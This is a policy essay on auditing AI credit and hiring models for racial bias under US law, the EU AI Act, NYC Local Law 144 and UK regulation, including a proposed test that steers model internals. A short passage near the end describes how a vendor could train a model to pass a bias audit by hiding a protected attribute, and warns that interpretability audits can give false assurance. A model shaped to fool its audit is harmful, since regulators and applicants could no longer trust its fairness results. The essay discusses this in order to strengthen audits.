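Unequal processing resembles disparate treatment more closely than disparate impact, because disparate treatment concerns how an employer reached a decision. Since 1991, Title VII has made it unlawful for race to be a "motivating factor" in an employment practice, even when other factors played a part. An employer who proves it would have made the same decision anyway avoids damages but has still broken the law. Showing that a model's decision stays the same when the applicant's race is swapped looks much like that proof. A rejected applicant could therefore argue that race counted in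 the model's calculation even though it did not change the result.

The employer could reply that only people have motives, and that nobody at the company intended the penalty or knew of it. It could also argue that race has no net effect on a score when the penalty and its compensation cancel exactly. But the compensation might create a separate problem under Title VII, which forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by race. A unit that adds a point for one group resembles such an adjustment.

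### Federal enforcement in 2026

In June 2026, the Justice Department advised against the usual reading of disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, regardless of the employer's likely intent. It reads disparate impact as covering only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

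Lawyers disagree about which agencies the opinion binds. The National Law Review describes it as binding on all federal agencies, while the law firm Epstein Becker Green, in *The Death of Disparate Impact*, considers it binding only on the EEOC. The opinion does not change the statute or the precedents. Workers can therefore still bring private claims unless courts rule otherwise, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*.

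The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made a similar change for lending. Its revised rule, effective July 21, 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that the new reading contradicts 50 years of decisions by Congress, courts and regulators. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out that courts may not accept the new reading.

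An agency that looks for intent has more reason to ask how a lender reached its decisions. A model's internals might become relevant, especially if the lender knew about a penalty and kept using the model. But the new policy may also discourage companies from looking for bias. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion can make it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

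### What audit rules cover

The EU's AI Act, New York City's hiring law and the UK's financial regulators all address bias in AI, but none of the provisions described here requires testing internal representations.

EU law requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination (European Commission, *Article 10*, as of July 27, 2026). They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. A developer could study activations to see whether biased data had affected the model, but Article 10 doesn't require this.

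Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), but the duties do not apply to them yet. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, moved the start date for stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, partly because technical standards were late. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028.

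The same amendment added Article 4a, which could affect how auditors study a model's internals. It lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they may not give anyone else access to the sensitive data. Auditors can swap attributes in invented applications without any sensitive data. But they would need each applicant's ethnicity to train a probe on real files, so the developer would probably have to run that test itself.

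New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. As New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York* stood in late 2025, an auditor had to calculate how often the tool selected people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The main result is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate for the group}}{\text{highest selection rate for any group}}$$

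In the city's example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (about 44 per cent) and 412 of 797 White applicants (about 52 per cent). The ratio of the Black selection rate to the White rate is 0.84. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. These calculations compare different people with different qualifications, so they don't test whether the output stays the same when only the protected attribute changes, or what happens inside the model.

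Combining results across jobs can also hide bias. If a tool favours White applicants for one job and Black applicants by the same amount for another, the two groups' pooled rates may be equal. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

The law was still in effect in August 2026, according to employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026). But in a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

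For the UK, Tripathy and Buckmann cite DP5/22, a 2022 discussion paper from the Bank of England and two other financial regulators. It repeats the government's aims that AI should be "appropriately transparent and explainable" and that firms should build in considerations of fairness. The discussion paper is not binding, but lenders must comply with the Equality Act 2010, which covers both less favourable treatment because of race and neutral rules that put a racial group at an unjustified disadvantage. Both involve some disadvantage to people, which would be hard to show if the model's decisions and all its other outputs were equal.

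### Testing outputs and internals together

Tripathy and Buckmann propose a two-part audit. The first part is the usual test of outputs. In the second, the vendor would compute difference vectors for attributes such as race, gender and age, add them to the model layers where decisions are most sensitive, and show that outcomes do not systematically change. They also suggest testing whether a model stays fair under hostile prompts, fine-tuning and changes to its architecture. This is their own proposal and does not represent Bank of England policy.

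Almost any model would fail the steering test as worded, because a strong enough push along a vector that affects the margin will change decisions. A regulator would need to add the limits and comparisons from the stricter experiment described earlier.

Fine-tuning raises a similar difficulty, because anyone with a model's parameters can train it to discriminate. The vendor of an open-weight model therefore can't promise that it will stay fair, but could report how much training it takes to make the model reject applicants with Black-associated names, compared with applicants from a particular county.

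An audit that finds no unequal processing could also be misleading. Tripathy and Buckmann warn that audits based on sparse autoencoder features may offer "a false sense of security", because their own autoencoders missed the racial signal that steering seemed to reveal.

The proposal does not specify what a regulator should do about a model that passes the output test but fails the internal one. Banning the model would be hard to justify without reliable figures for false alarms. The regulator could instead require more output tests where the internal result points to a weakness. For example, if small pushes change only narrow approvals, the vendor could run thousands of attribute swaps on borderline applications.

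### Who can run the internal tests?

Anyone can run both the output test and the internal test on an open-weight model, but many companies rent closed models. A bank that does this can run only the output test, because it receives only the model's text. Karvonen and Marks faced the same limit with commercial models. Testing an open-weight model instead would reveal little about a closed one, since even two open-weight models, Gemma and Qwen, showed opposite asymmetries in the mortgage experiment.

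A regulator could ask a vendor to run the tests and report the results, but the vendor would then choose the names, layers and steering strengths. The vendor might also train its model to pass, as Dimanov and colleagues trained classifiers to make a protected attribute look unimportant. To reduce this risk, the regulator could keep the names and prompts secret, send the vendor a program to run on its own machines, and collect only the margins. The vendor would not have to release its parameters, but the regulator would still need a way to check that the vendor had tested the model it sells.

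Existing legal powers offer limited help with auditing a model's internal representations. Article 74 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets national authorities demand a high-risk system's source code when other checks have proved insufficient, but the code that runs a model does not include its trained parameters. Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for having an audit done, but the employer may have no contractual right to the vendor's activations. The law requires a new audit each year, but a result about a model's internals may be out of date as soon as the vendor updates the model or a customer fine-tunes it.
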